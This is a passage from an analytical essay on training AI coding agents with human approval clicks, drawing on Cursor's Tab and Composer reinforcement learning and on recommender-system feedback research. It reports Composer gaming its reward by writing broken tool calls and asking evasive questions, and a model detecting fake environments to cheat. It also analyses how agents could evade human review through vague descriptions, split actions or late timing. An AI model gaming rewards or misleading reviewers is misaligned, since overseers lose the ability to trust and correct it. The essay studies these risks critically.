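All of these systems count a prediction as correct if it matches the user's answer, which is a poor test when the answers are habitual. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always predicts Yes would be 97% accurate without ever blocking an action. That accuracy is slightly higher than the Android model's best result.

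Predicting approvals can remove even the little protection that careless review provides. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, so a model that can't tell which ones they would refuse does best by predicting Yes for all of them. It would predict most clicks correctly but catch none of the dangerous commands. A model that could recognise the kinds of command people usually refuse would do better, but users who approve out of habit provide few refusals to learn from.

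If a user approves at least 90% of requests, Hedwig infers that they want fewer prompts and skips its check on low-risk plans. A perfect reviewer of a mostly safe agent would reach that threshold, but so would someone who approves everything without reading. Hedwig keeps some safeguards for these users, including prompts for security-sensitive files.

Five approvals are also weak evidence that similar actions are safe. Five approvals from a user who answers like Anthropic's testers would cut the odds of danger by not quite half, even if the user's mistakes were independent of each other.

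These systems have a reasonable defence, since someone who was going to click Yes anyway loses little when the system clicks for them and may prefer fewer interruptions. But a habitual click shows at most that the person would click Yes again to a similar prompt, not that they would accept the action if they understood it. A system that extends the answer to new files or commands relies on something closer to the second claim. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and their warning applies here.

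Wijesekera and colleagues saw part of this risk in 2017. Prompting users more than once about the same kind of request improved their model, but they warned that the extra prompts could cause habituation and make the answers less reliable. They also found that the model had low confidence in its predictions for only ten of their 131 participants, none of whom were Defaulters. A system that prompts users only when its confidence is low would therefore prompt Defaulters least. Some Defaulters may have had firm views, but the system could not distinguish them from people who click without reading.

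Better records could help separate careful approvals from inattentive ones. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes as well as whether they approve them. It could use this to give less weight to quick answers, although a quick answer doesn't always mean the developer wasn't paying attention.

Once a system stops asking for approval, it no longer gets the answers that might correct it. Hedwig lets users see what it has inferred and revoke one permission without losing the rest, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. In the branch example, the colleague looking for `tax-2025` might be the first to notice.

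## How accepted and rejected suggestions become rewards

Training on clicks changes which actions a model proposes, while a saved rule only changes which actions need a click. The most detailed public account of such training is about Cursor Tab, an autocomplete tool that is much simpler than an agent. It is part of the Cursor code editor and predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company turned those keypresses into rewards for a version it released in September 2025.

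### From a keypress to a new model

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Often the code on the screen doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, however good the model is, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. The best output is then no suggestion at all. In 2022, GitHub Copilot handled this with a separate filter, which scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing, so it used reinforcement learning:

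1. The model produces a suggestion or stays silent. Its output is partly random, so it tries different things in similar situations.
2. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion, or doesn't.
3. Cursor gives the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence.
4. A policy-gradient update adjusts the model to make outputs with positive rewards more likely and outputs with negative rewards less likely.
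5. Cursor sends the new model to users and collects their responses to it. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and then the cycle starts again.

The update in the fourth step follows a standard formula:

change in θ ∝ average of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for the model's output and R for the reward. π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that output, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change θ to make the output more likely. A negative reward reverses that direction. All else being equal, one acceptance changes θ three times as much as one rejection.

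The average has to come from outputs of the current model. After an update, the old responses are from the previous model, so Cursor quickly deploys the new one to gather fresh data.

### Why the threshold is 25%

Suppose the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p. Its expected reward is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making no suggestion earns 0, so suggesting has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A designer who wants a different threshold t can give 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues use the 25% version to illustrate the idea. Their actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere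 in the code and suggest more.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected, which is an improvement for an autocomplete tool.

Cursor's result doesn't show that keypresses make a better reward than the alternatives. In November 2025, GitHub released a new model for a similar Copilot feature, which showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. GitHub's reinforcement learning for that feature used rewards from a large reasoning model that graded the suggestions. RLinf, an outside team that reproduced Cursor's method, didn't have enough real users and also used a model to score the completions,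 so its results provide little evidence about learning from people.

Tab is also close to the best case for learning from a keypress. The full suggestion is on the screen, the programmer knows what they were about to type, and they can easily delete a bad suggestion after accepting it. None of this is reliably true when an agent asks to run a command. The random variation in the first step is also more dangerous for an agent, because it has to propose a risky action to someone to find out whether users approve it, and the action runs if that person says Yes.

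### The same reward applied to dangerous actions

Suppose a developer copied the illustrative Tab reward and gave an agent 0.75 for each approved action, −0.25 for each refused one and 0 for proposing nothing. No company has said that it trains an agent this way. The expected reward for proposing a dangerous action would be its chance of approval minus 0.25, so the agent would earn more on average by proposing such actions than by proposing nothing if reviewers caught fewer than 75% of them.

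| Source of the approval rate for dangerous actions | Chance of approval | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | +0.614 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with a short description of the action | 55.0% | +0.300 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the combined effect of the action and earlier steps | 24.2% | −0.008 |

The last two rows have the same reward and the same kinds of action, but the sign flips because the prompt is different. A prompt's design would in effect be part of the reward, even if its designers had never spoken to the people who trained the model.

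The expected reward is only just negative, though. The 24.2% comes from 29 approvals of 120 unsafe actions, and two more approvals would have made the expected reward positive again. The safest reading is that the better prompt would remove most of the incentive to propose dangerous actions without creating much incentive to avoid them.

Sometimes an agent can also do the job safely. If users approve the safe action 97% of the time, it earns 0.72 on average, compared with 0.614 for the dangerous one, so training would favour the safe action. But if users approve 95% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the lead shrinks from 0.106 to 0.02, and even a small extra reward for finishing sooner could outweigh it. Where no safe action would do the job, such as when the user's request can't be met without a permission they haven't given, the relevant comparison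 is between the dangerous action and silence.

A developer could respond by raising the threshold, for example to t = 0.9, so that an approval adds 0.1 to the reward and a refusal subtracts 0.9. A dangerous action with an 86.4% chance of approval would then lose 0.036 on average, and a safe one with a 97% chance would gain 0.07. Late in a session, however, the dangerous action's average reward would be positive again, at 0.05. Users also approve only 61% of plans, so presenting one would lose 0.29 on average, and the agent would learn to avoid the kind of request that users seem to examine most closely.

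### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Most of its training happens in simulated coding sessions, which can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that they were also training Composer on the responses of real users, an approach they call real-time RL. They collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from use of the current model, convert users' responses into rewards and update the model. If the new version passes tests for regressions, they deploy it. One cycle takes about five hours.

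Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits by the agent were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the number of users or the margins of error, so it's hard to know how meaningful the first two figures are. Both are still more useful measures than a click. A programmer who keeps an edit has had time to find faults in it, although some code is kept without anyone looking at it.

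Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Both came from decisions about which behaviour to count.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model writes to read a file or run a command. If a call was invalid, such as one in the wrong format, Cursor threw the example away. Composer learned to write broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because then it never received a negative reward.

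Training can encourage an output even when examples of it are discarded. A discarded example has no direct effect on the model, but on a task that the model usually fails, its valid attempts keep receiving negative rewards, and each update makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, the outputs that aren't penalized become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

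The second involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward over code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Under the Tab reward, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average, while a question would earn 0. Editing would become the better choice once the chance of acceptance passed 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, kept that from ever happening. Without a change, they say, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. They caught the problem through monitoring and modified the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but haven't published the new formula.

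The details of that fix matter because questions are often the right response. An agent told to "clean up old branches" should ask whether the user means the branches on the shared server. The reward was the same for a question that resolves a real ambiguity and one that avoids a hard edit. If a developer penalised all questions, the agent would ask fewer evasive ones, but it would also guess more often about which branches to delete.

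### What an agent could change besides the action

An agent rewarded for approvals could improve its score by proposing better actions or by keeping the same action and changing its context. The evidence for the second route is uneven.

| What the agent changes | How this could raise its reward | What researchers or developers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A vague summary hides the risk | Only predicted for training on permission clicks |
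| Size | Many small steps each earn an easy Yes, or a long command hides one bad part | Observed in code suggestions, only predicted for permission prompts |
| Timing | A risky request arrives when the user has stopped reading | Only predicted |
| Whether it asks | The agent avoids the step that produces a penalty | Observed in Composer's edits and tool calls, only predicted for permission prompts |

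There is some evidence that an agent's wording can mislead a reviewer, even without training on approvals. When Anthropic let Claude Code's automated reviewer see the agent's messages and command output, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test cases of overreach. Anthropic thinks this was partly because a longer record gave the agent's framing more opportunity to influence the decision. That reviewer was a model, so its results may not carry over to people.

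**Size.** According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began optimising for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. Under the illustrative Tab reward, a ten-line suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average. If the model splits the same code into ten single-line suggestions, each with a 90% chance, they earn an average total of 6.5.

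GitHub also saw the opposite problem. An early version of its reinforcement learning favoured long completions, and the model padded them with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary. The reward scored suggestions on quality, relevance and helpfulness, and GitHub doesn't say that it included users' keypresses. The example is therefore good evidence that models will exploit a reward that favours length, but not that rewarding accepted suggestions leads them to do so.

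**Timing.** Tab learns when to make a suggestion, as Cursor intended. An agent might learn to save risky requests for late in a session, when Anthropic's testers caught fewer of them. Under the Tab reward, it would gain 0.12 by waiting. But it can't always wait, because the next step of a task may depend on the risky one. This is probably the least likely of the four to become a serious problem.

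Composer's questions and broken calls both let it avoid a judgement that was likely to go badly. An agent that learned from permission clicks might avoid the prompt itself. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, during training in simulated sessions, the model sometimes began to do everything through the terminal and stopped using its other tools. No user's approval was involved, and Cursor says it adds rewards to counter such habits when it notices them. But the same habit could help an agent avoid prompts, because an edit made through the terminal may not trigger one if the user has saved a broad rule allowing Python commands. If a prompt does appear, it usually shows one raw command, without the line-by-line comparison that many products show for file edits.

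OpenAI's Codex has a mode called Auto-review, in which a second agent answers approval requests in the user's place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that OpenAI monitors for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and that the program stops the agent after repeated denials. They don't report how often such attempts occur.

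### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, since the model can exploit a flaw anywhere from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat in effect shows developers a flaw they can fix.

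In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that it's in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes that problem. Real use also produces evidence that accepting or rejecting a suggestion doesn't, such as an angry message an hour later.

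Cursor's own two examples offer less support. They became bug reports because someone at Cursor was monitoring the right metric. The company noticed the fall in editing because it was tracking the editing rate, and it doesn't credit users with discovering either problem. Needless questions presumably annoyed some users, but their responses were already feeding into the reward, which kept encouraging the questions until engineers changed it.

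The argument also assumes, as Jackson and colleagues state, that the reward captures what users want. A permission click fails this condition in the cases where it matters most. Someone who approves the branch deletion without realising that it includes `tax-2025` sees no reason to complain, and their colleague might discover the loss a week later. Cursor could have released 33 more versions by then, at one new model every five hours, and the colleague's complaint might never reach the system that rewarded the deletion.

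Cursor handles the noise in users' responses by using a lot of data. Jackson and colleagues say that real-time RL needs large batches to make progress. Large batches average out random errors, but not errors that lean in one direction or that an agent has learned to cause. For the dangerous action with an 86.4% chance of approval, more data only makes it more certain that training will encourage the action.

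Large batches would be useful with the better of the two prompts from Hossain and colleagues. The average reward with that prompt is so close to zero that it would take about 10,000 examples to tell that it's negative. So more data helps if the prompt already leads people to refuse most dangerous actions, and makes things worse if it doesn't.

Cursor expects feedback to change as agents work for longer. A user who comes back after several hours will judge a finished piece of work, which Jackson and colleagues think will make feedback rarer but clearer. That might well be better evidence than an approval of one command. The drawback is that a single bad step barely affects the final reward for a long session. In its description of Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, in a session with hundreds of other calls.

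To solve this, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong call and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint. The same method might teach an agent to list branches by author before deleting them. But something first has to identify the deletion as the mistake, and a careless approval doesn't provide that information.

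### What vendors say about training on permission clicks

The published policies cover code, conversations and ratings, and some also cover accepted edits. GitHub's policy, Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* don't mention clicks on permission prompts. The table applies to individual users whose settings allow training.

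| Product | What the company says it may use for training | Wording that might cover a permission click |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Accepted or modified outputs, prompts, code context, thumbs ratings | "Interactions with Copilot features" |
| Claude Code | Chats and coding sessions, thumbs ratings | The coding session, if the stored record includes the user's answers |
| Codex | The user's content, and conversations on which they gave feedback | "Content" |
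| Cursor | Code, prompts and editor actions | "Other code data and actions" |

Cursor comes closest to describing the practice. It trains on users' responses to Composer, and its policy covers "actions" in general. But Jackson and colleagues don't list the responses they use, so it's unclear whether they include clicks that let Composer run a command.

Anthropic is more specific about some other clicks. Claude Code occasionally asks users how a session is going, and Anthropic says it can't use the answers to train its models, even if the user then agrees to share the session's transcript. But it can train on a conversation that a user rates with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI can too, even if the user has opted out of training. Codex has a separate setting for training on "full environments". Neither company says which of these rules applies when a user approves a command.

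A company could also train on a session without using its approvals as rewards. For example, if a user refuses a command and explains why, the explanation becomes part of the conversation. A model trained to imitate or predict such conversations could learn from the refusal even if nobody scored it. The policies don't distinguish between this kind of training and using approvals as rewards.

Human approvals and refusals have a documented role in testing. To check that Auto-review wouldn't block too much legitimate work, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of the escalated actions. This test counts every human approval as correct, so if a tired employee had approved a dangerous command, blocking it would count as an error. OpenAI tests for danger separately with synthetic cases, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of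 those that involved overreach. Anthropic drew its 52 test cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It describes them as a test set and doesn't say that it trained on them.

Tests like these can still shape a model, because developers use them to decide what to release. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its edit suggestions and gives the most promising ones to a small share of users, partly to compare their acceptance rates. Over the summer of 2025, it tested nearly 30 candidates and released none. If a company chose between versions of an agent by how often users approved their actions, it would favour a version that described its actions more vaguely or timed its requests better, even if it had never used clicks as rewards.

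## What recommender systems learned from clicks

Search engines and recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each person sees, have trained on one-tap feedback for far longer than agents have. In 2002, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims published a method for training search engines on clicks. By April 2023, Twitter was ranking tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply or linger for two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

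A recommender system predicts which items a person is most likely to click on and shows those first. It then trains on which ones the person clicks, and its new predictions determine what the person sees next. A click therefore depends on both what the person wants and what the system showed, and the log doesn't separate the two. An agent trained on approvals would have the same problem, since users can only answer the requests it makes.

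### People can't click on what they don't see

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so a result can get more clicks just because it appears higher. This is called position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that a person clicks on a result if they look at it and then decide it is useful. In the paper's main simulations, the chance of looking at a result is 1 divided by its position, so simulated users look at the tenth result 10% of the time.

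Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Result A is at the top, and 300 of them would find it useful. Result B is in tenth place, and 600 would find it useful. Everyone sees A, but only 10% see B. If people click on every useful result they see, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 60, so A looks five times as good. Dividing each click by the chance that the person saw the result corrects for this difference and gives the right totals, 300/1 = 300 for A and 60/0.1 = 600 for B.

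To compare possible new rankings, Joachims and colleagues add up the new positions of the results that people clicked on, with the same weights:

loss = (1/n) × Σ [new position / chance of seeing the old position]

Here n is the number of searches, and a lower loss is better. Putting A first and B second gives a loss of 1.5, and the reverse gives 1.2, so B should go first. Without the weights, the losses would be 0.42 and 0.66, and A would stay first.

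To estimate how likely people are to look at each position, Joachims and colleagues ran an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with a randomly chosen lower one before people saw the list. If 40% of people click a result at the top but only 10% click it in sixth place, people are a quarter as likely to look at sixth place as at the top. The method needs only these relative chances.

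In the simulations, about a third of the clicks were mistakes. A ranker trained on unweighted clicks barely improved as the number of clicks grew, while one trained on weighted clicks approached the results of training on complete expert ratings. With few clicks, however, the weighted ranker did worse, because a single click far down the list could have a large weight. Limiting the largest weights helped. On the live search engine, the weighted ranker won 95 head-to-head comparisons with the unweighted one, lost 60 and tied 102.

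This correction can't simply carry over to approvals, because people often approve prompts they haven't read, whereas they don't click on search results they haven't seen. Dividing each approval by the chance that the user was reading would give the most weight to approvals of the prompts users were least likely to have read, which are the weakest evidence of what they find acceptable.

Weighting refusals makes more sense. The share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% to 5% over a session. If declining attention explains the entire drop, a late refusal should count 3.4 times as much as an early one. Other developers could estimate such weights by running the same kind of test, but the weights would also give mistaken refusals more influence.

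### Training on the system's own choices

The loop can distort what a system learns even if people see everything it shows them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, with ten new items arriving every round. The users knew most of an item's value to them in advance and favoured items near the top of their lists. Each recommender trained once in one version, while in another it retrained every round on choices that its earlier recommendations had influenced.

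Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above that level and kept growing for every recommender except one that chose at random, without giving users any extra value. The users who got the least value had generally become the most like their neighbours.

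The result depends partly on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired users by the recommender's own estimate of their tastes, which changes each time it retrains. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that pairing people by their true preferences is just as reasonable. It finds that, with this pairing, some recommenders don't make people more alike than the ideal one does. But Chaney and colleagues also found excess overlap between randomly paired users, which the choice of partner can't explain. The evidence probably gives more support to the claim that repeated training narrows what people choose overall than to the claim that it always pushes similar people together.

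In that simulation, people's preferences stayed fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when recommendations change those preferences. In their simulations, a person's interest in an item usually moves a little one way after they click on it and the other way after they see it without clicking. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest eventually drifts without limit if the system keeps showing the same item. The recommender affects only how quickly this happens.

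Better predictions can speed up the drift. A system that has perfect information about someone's interests and always shows the top items keeps reinforcing the strongest interests. Among the five recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the two with perfect information caused the fastest drift and random selection caused the slowest. The other two, which tried unfamiliar items to learn about them, fell in between. A steadily growing supply of new items can prevent the drift, because the system no longer has to repeat old ones.

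The theory suggests a possible problem for approvals. If users become a little readier to say Yes each time they do so and nothing goes wrong, an agent that accurately predicts approvals would keep making the requests that strengthen the habit of approving. However, the theory doesn't show how strongly real people's interests respond to recommendations, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that field studies conflict.

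### Engagement and considered preference

A system that corrects for position and for its own influence could still learn the wrong thing, because people sometimes click on things they would rather not see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, even though the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

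In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, there is a chance p that the impulsive side moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to continue. There is also a chance q after each item that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. If an item is worth v on average until then, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, a visit gives

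items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − W × items viewed

With invented values of q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, making the content more tempting has these effects:

| Chance that an item triggers an impulse | Items viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19, if the person visits | −4, so the person stays away |

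A platform that tracks only viewing would regard the first two increases as improvements, then lose the user at the third. But more viewing can also be good for users. If better content raised q to 0.95 and triggered no impulses, people would view 20 items and get a net value of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants people to be happy but mistakenly thinks their behaviour shows what they want.

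Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, presented in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but overall, people said they wanted to see its choices only slightly more than the latest tweets (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see its political choices less (0.18).

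Asking people directly has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be happy to read.

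More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better guides to people's values than others. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed values they didn't. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies matched poorly, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

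Replies take more effort than likes, but that alone doesn't make them a better guide to someone's values. However, Epstein and colleagues had engagement data from only 149 people and didn't test whether replies caused the mismatch between the algorithm's choices and people's values. A second study found that the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values, but not Democrats'.

Platforms may not have to give up much to rank posts by something better than engagement. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of a feed that reduced the reach of very frequent posters and toxic posts. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

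### When a refusal changes little

Many platforms let people reject a recommendation, but the effect on later recommendations can be small. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes how Mozilla tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing in the control group, based on random assignment. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected video.

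| What the button sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla points out that the two more effective controls resemble instructions, while the other two express a preference. Even after people gave the instruction "Don't recommend channel", that channel still supplied about 0.1% of their recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Some of the people who chose it may have watched the channel again, although Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

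Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports YouTube's objection that the study didn't take into account how its systems work. The objection has some merit because Mozilla counted every similar recommendation as unwanted, and someone who rejects one horror video may still want to see others. But that ambiguity affects all the groups, and it's hard to see why someone would press a button labelled "Stop Recommending" if they wanted to keep getting 89% of the similar videos.

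A newer test of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), found a much larger effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues had automated accounts watch cooking videos, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts that responded to cooking videos in different ways. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching these videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before marking it, so the "Not interested" feedback outweighed the viewing.

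The TikTok accounts were far more persistent than most people, rejecting every video they saw on the topic. Participants in Mozilla's study who used the button at all rejected about five videos each over almost seven months. "Not interested" worked clearly better than skipping in ten of 15 further tests across three topics. When accounts started watching a topic again after rejecting it, its videos became significantly more common in five of the 15 tests. That isn't necessarily a fault, because watching the topic again suggested that the accounts' interests had changed.

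People rarely give this kind of feedback. In the data that *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses, 60% of users reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. This is partly because platforms often put the controls in menus. Among people who used the controls 50 times or fewer, Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos watched. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people tell a recommender what they want in their own words, which could also make clear whether they are rejecting one video or a whole topic.

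When a user refuses a request at an agent's approval prompt, the program blocks the action immediately. But the refusal can have almost no effect as training data, especially if users approve dozens of requests for each one they refuse. The agent may then propose the action again, even though users may reasonably assume it has learned not to.

### The outcomes that refusals hide

When a user refuses an action, nobody finds out what it would have done. If the user refuses the branch deletion, the log won't show whether anyone still needed `tax-2025`. Similarly, recommenders can't observe how someone would have responded to a video they never saw. *CoNRec* (2026) notes that many systems permanently remove items that a person dislikes, which prevents them from learning that the person has changed their mind.

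Suppose an agent proposes 100 branch deletions. Users approve 20 because they recognise the branches and know the work is finished, and none of these deletions causes harm. They refuse the other 80, of which 30 would have destroyed someone's work and 50 would have been harmless. A developer who looks only at completed deletions would conclude that deletion is safe, while one who treats every refusal as proof of danger would be wrong about 50 of the 80.

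Inverse weighting doesn't help here. Users approved 20% of the deletions, so each completed one would count five times, and the estimate would still be zero harmful deletions in 100. The correction works only if the chance of observing an outcome depends on things the log records, but here it depends on what users know about their branches. It also requires some chance of observing every relevant case, so it can't estimate outcomes for a kind of action that users always refuse.

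With standing permissions, the opposite information is missing. The action runs and its effects may become visible, but the user never says whether they would have allowed it if asked.

### Where approvals differ from clicks

A recommender can fill some of the gaps in its click data by experimenting. It can move a result up the list or show an unfamiliar video, and a bad guess usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time. An agent can't run refused deletions at random to see which ones were harmless. A developer could run them on a copy of the project, but that would show which branches disappear but not whether a colleague was relying on one of them.

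Approvals are also more explicit than most of the behaviour that recommenders learn from. Someone who clicks Yes usually knows that the click lets the agent go ahead, whereas someone who watches a video to the end hasn't agreed to anything. An approval is therefore better evidence of permission, but it isn't better evidence that the person thought carefully.

The biggest difference between feeds and approval prompts may be that prompts block work. Someone scrolling through a feed can easily ignore a video, so the system mostly misses things the person would have liked. Ignoring an approval prompt leaves the task unfinished, and clicking Yes is usually the easiest way to continue. The log therefore fills up with approvals of actions that some users would have refused if they had looked more closely. But blocking also produces an answer to every prompt, while recommenders almost never get a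 response to every item they show.

A feed also shows many items at once, so choosing one gives some evidence of how it compares with the rest, whereas most approval prompts offer a single action.

Someone who clicks on a disappointing video mostly wastes their own time, but a user who approves an AI agent's request to delete a branch may lose a colleague a week's work. Even a system that learned the user's considered preferences perfectly could miss what matters to that colleague.

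## What raters and users reward in language models

Developers of language models also train on people's reactions, and here researchers can often check those reactions against a known correct answer. The reactions come from paid raters and ordinary users, who respond under different conditions.

| | Paid raters | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Payment for each judgement, sometimes with a bonus for being right | Finishing their own task, with no reward for rating carefully |
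| Time | Minutes, often with a limit | No limit, but rating usually takes one tap |
| Instructions | Written criteria and practice examples | Usually none |
| Knowledge of the result | Rarely any, because the question is someone else's | Sometimes, but usually after they have rated |

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and paid them $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a message to give it a heart, but they earn nothing for it. Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that only about 0.1% of messages get one. Someone at an approval prompt has the same motives as a user and, like a user, no instructions, but has to answer every time, as a rater does.

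### How often raters agree

Even experts often disagree about which answer is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. A statistic called kappa adjusts for this, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

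κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) than for those on daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35), where taste matters more.

Suppose one report in each pair is better and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.714 when q is about 0.83. Raters this accurate would be useful, and averaging their judgments would remove most of their errors. But experts who share a bias also agree, so agreement alone can't show that they are right.

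Some disagreement between raters is about whether the difference between two answers matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Most approval prompts have no tie option, so a user who doesn't mind either way usually has to click Yes or No.

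People are also inconsistent in their own preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%). The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that it is worth recording the strength of a preference, which approval logs usually omit.

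### Confidence, length and agreement

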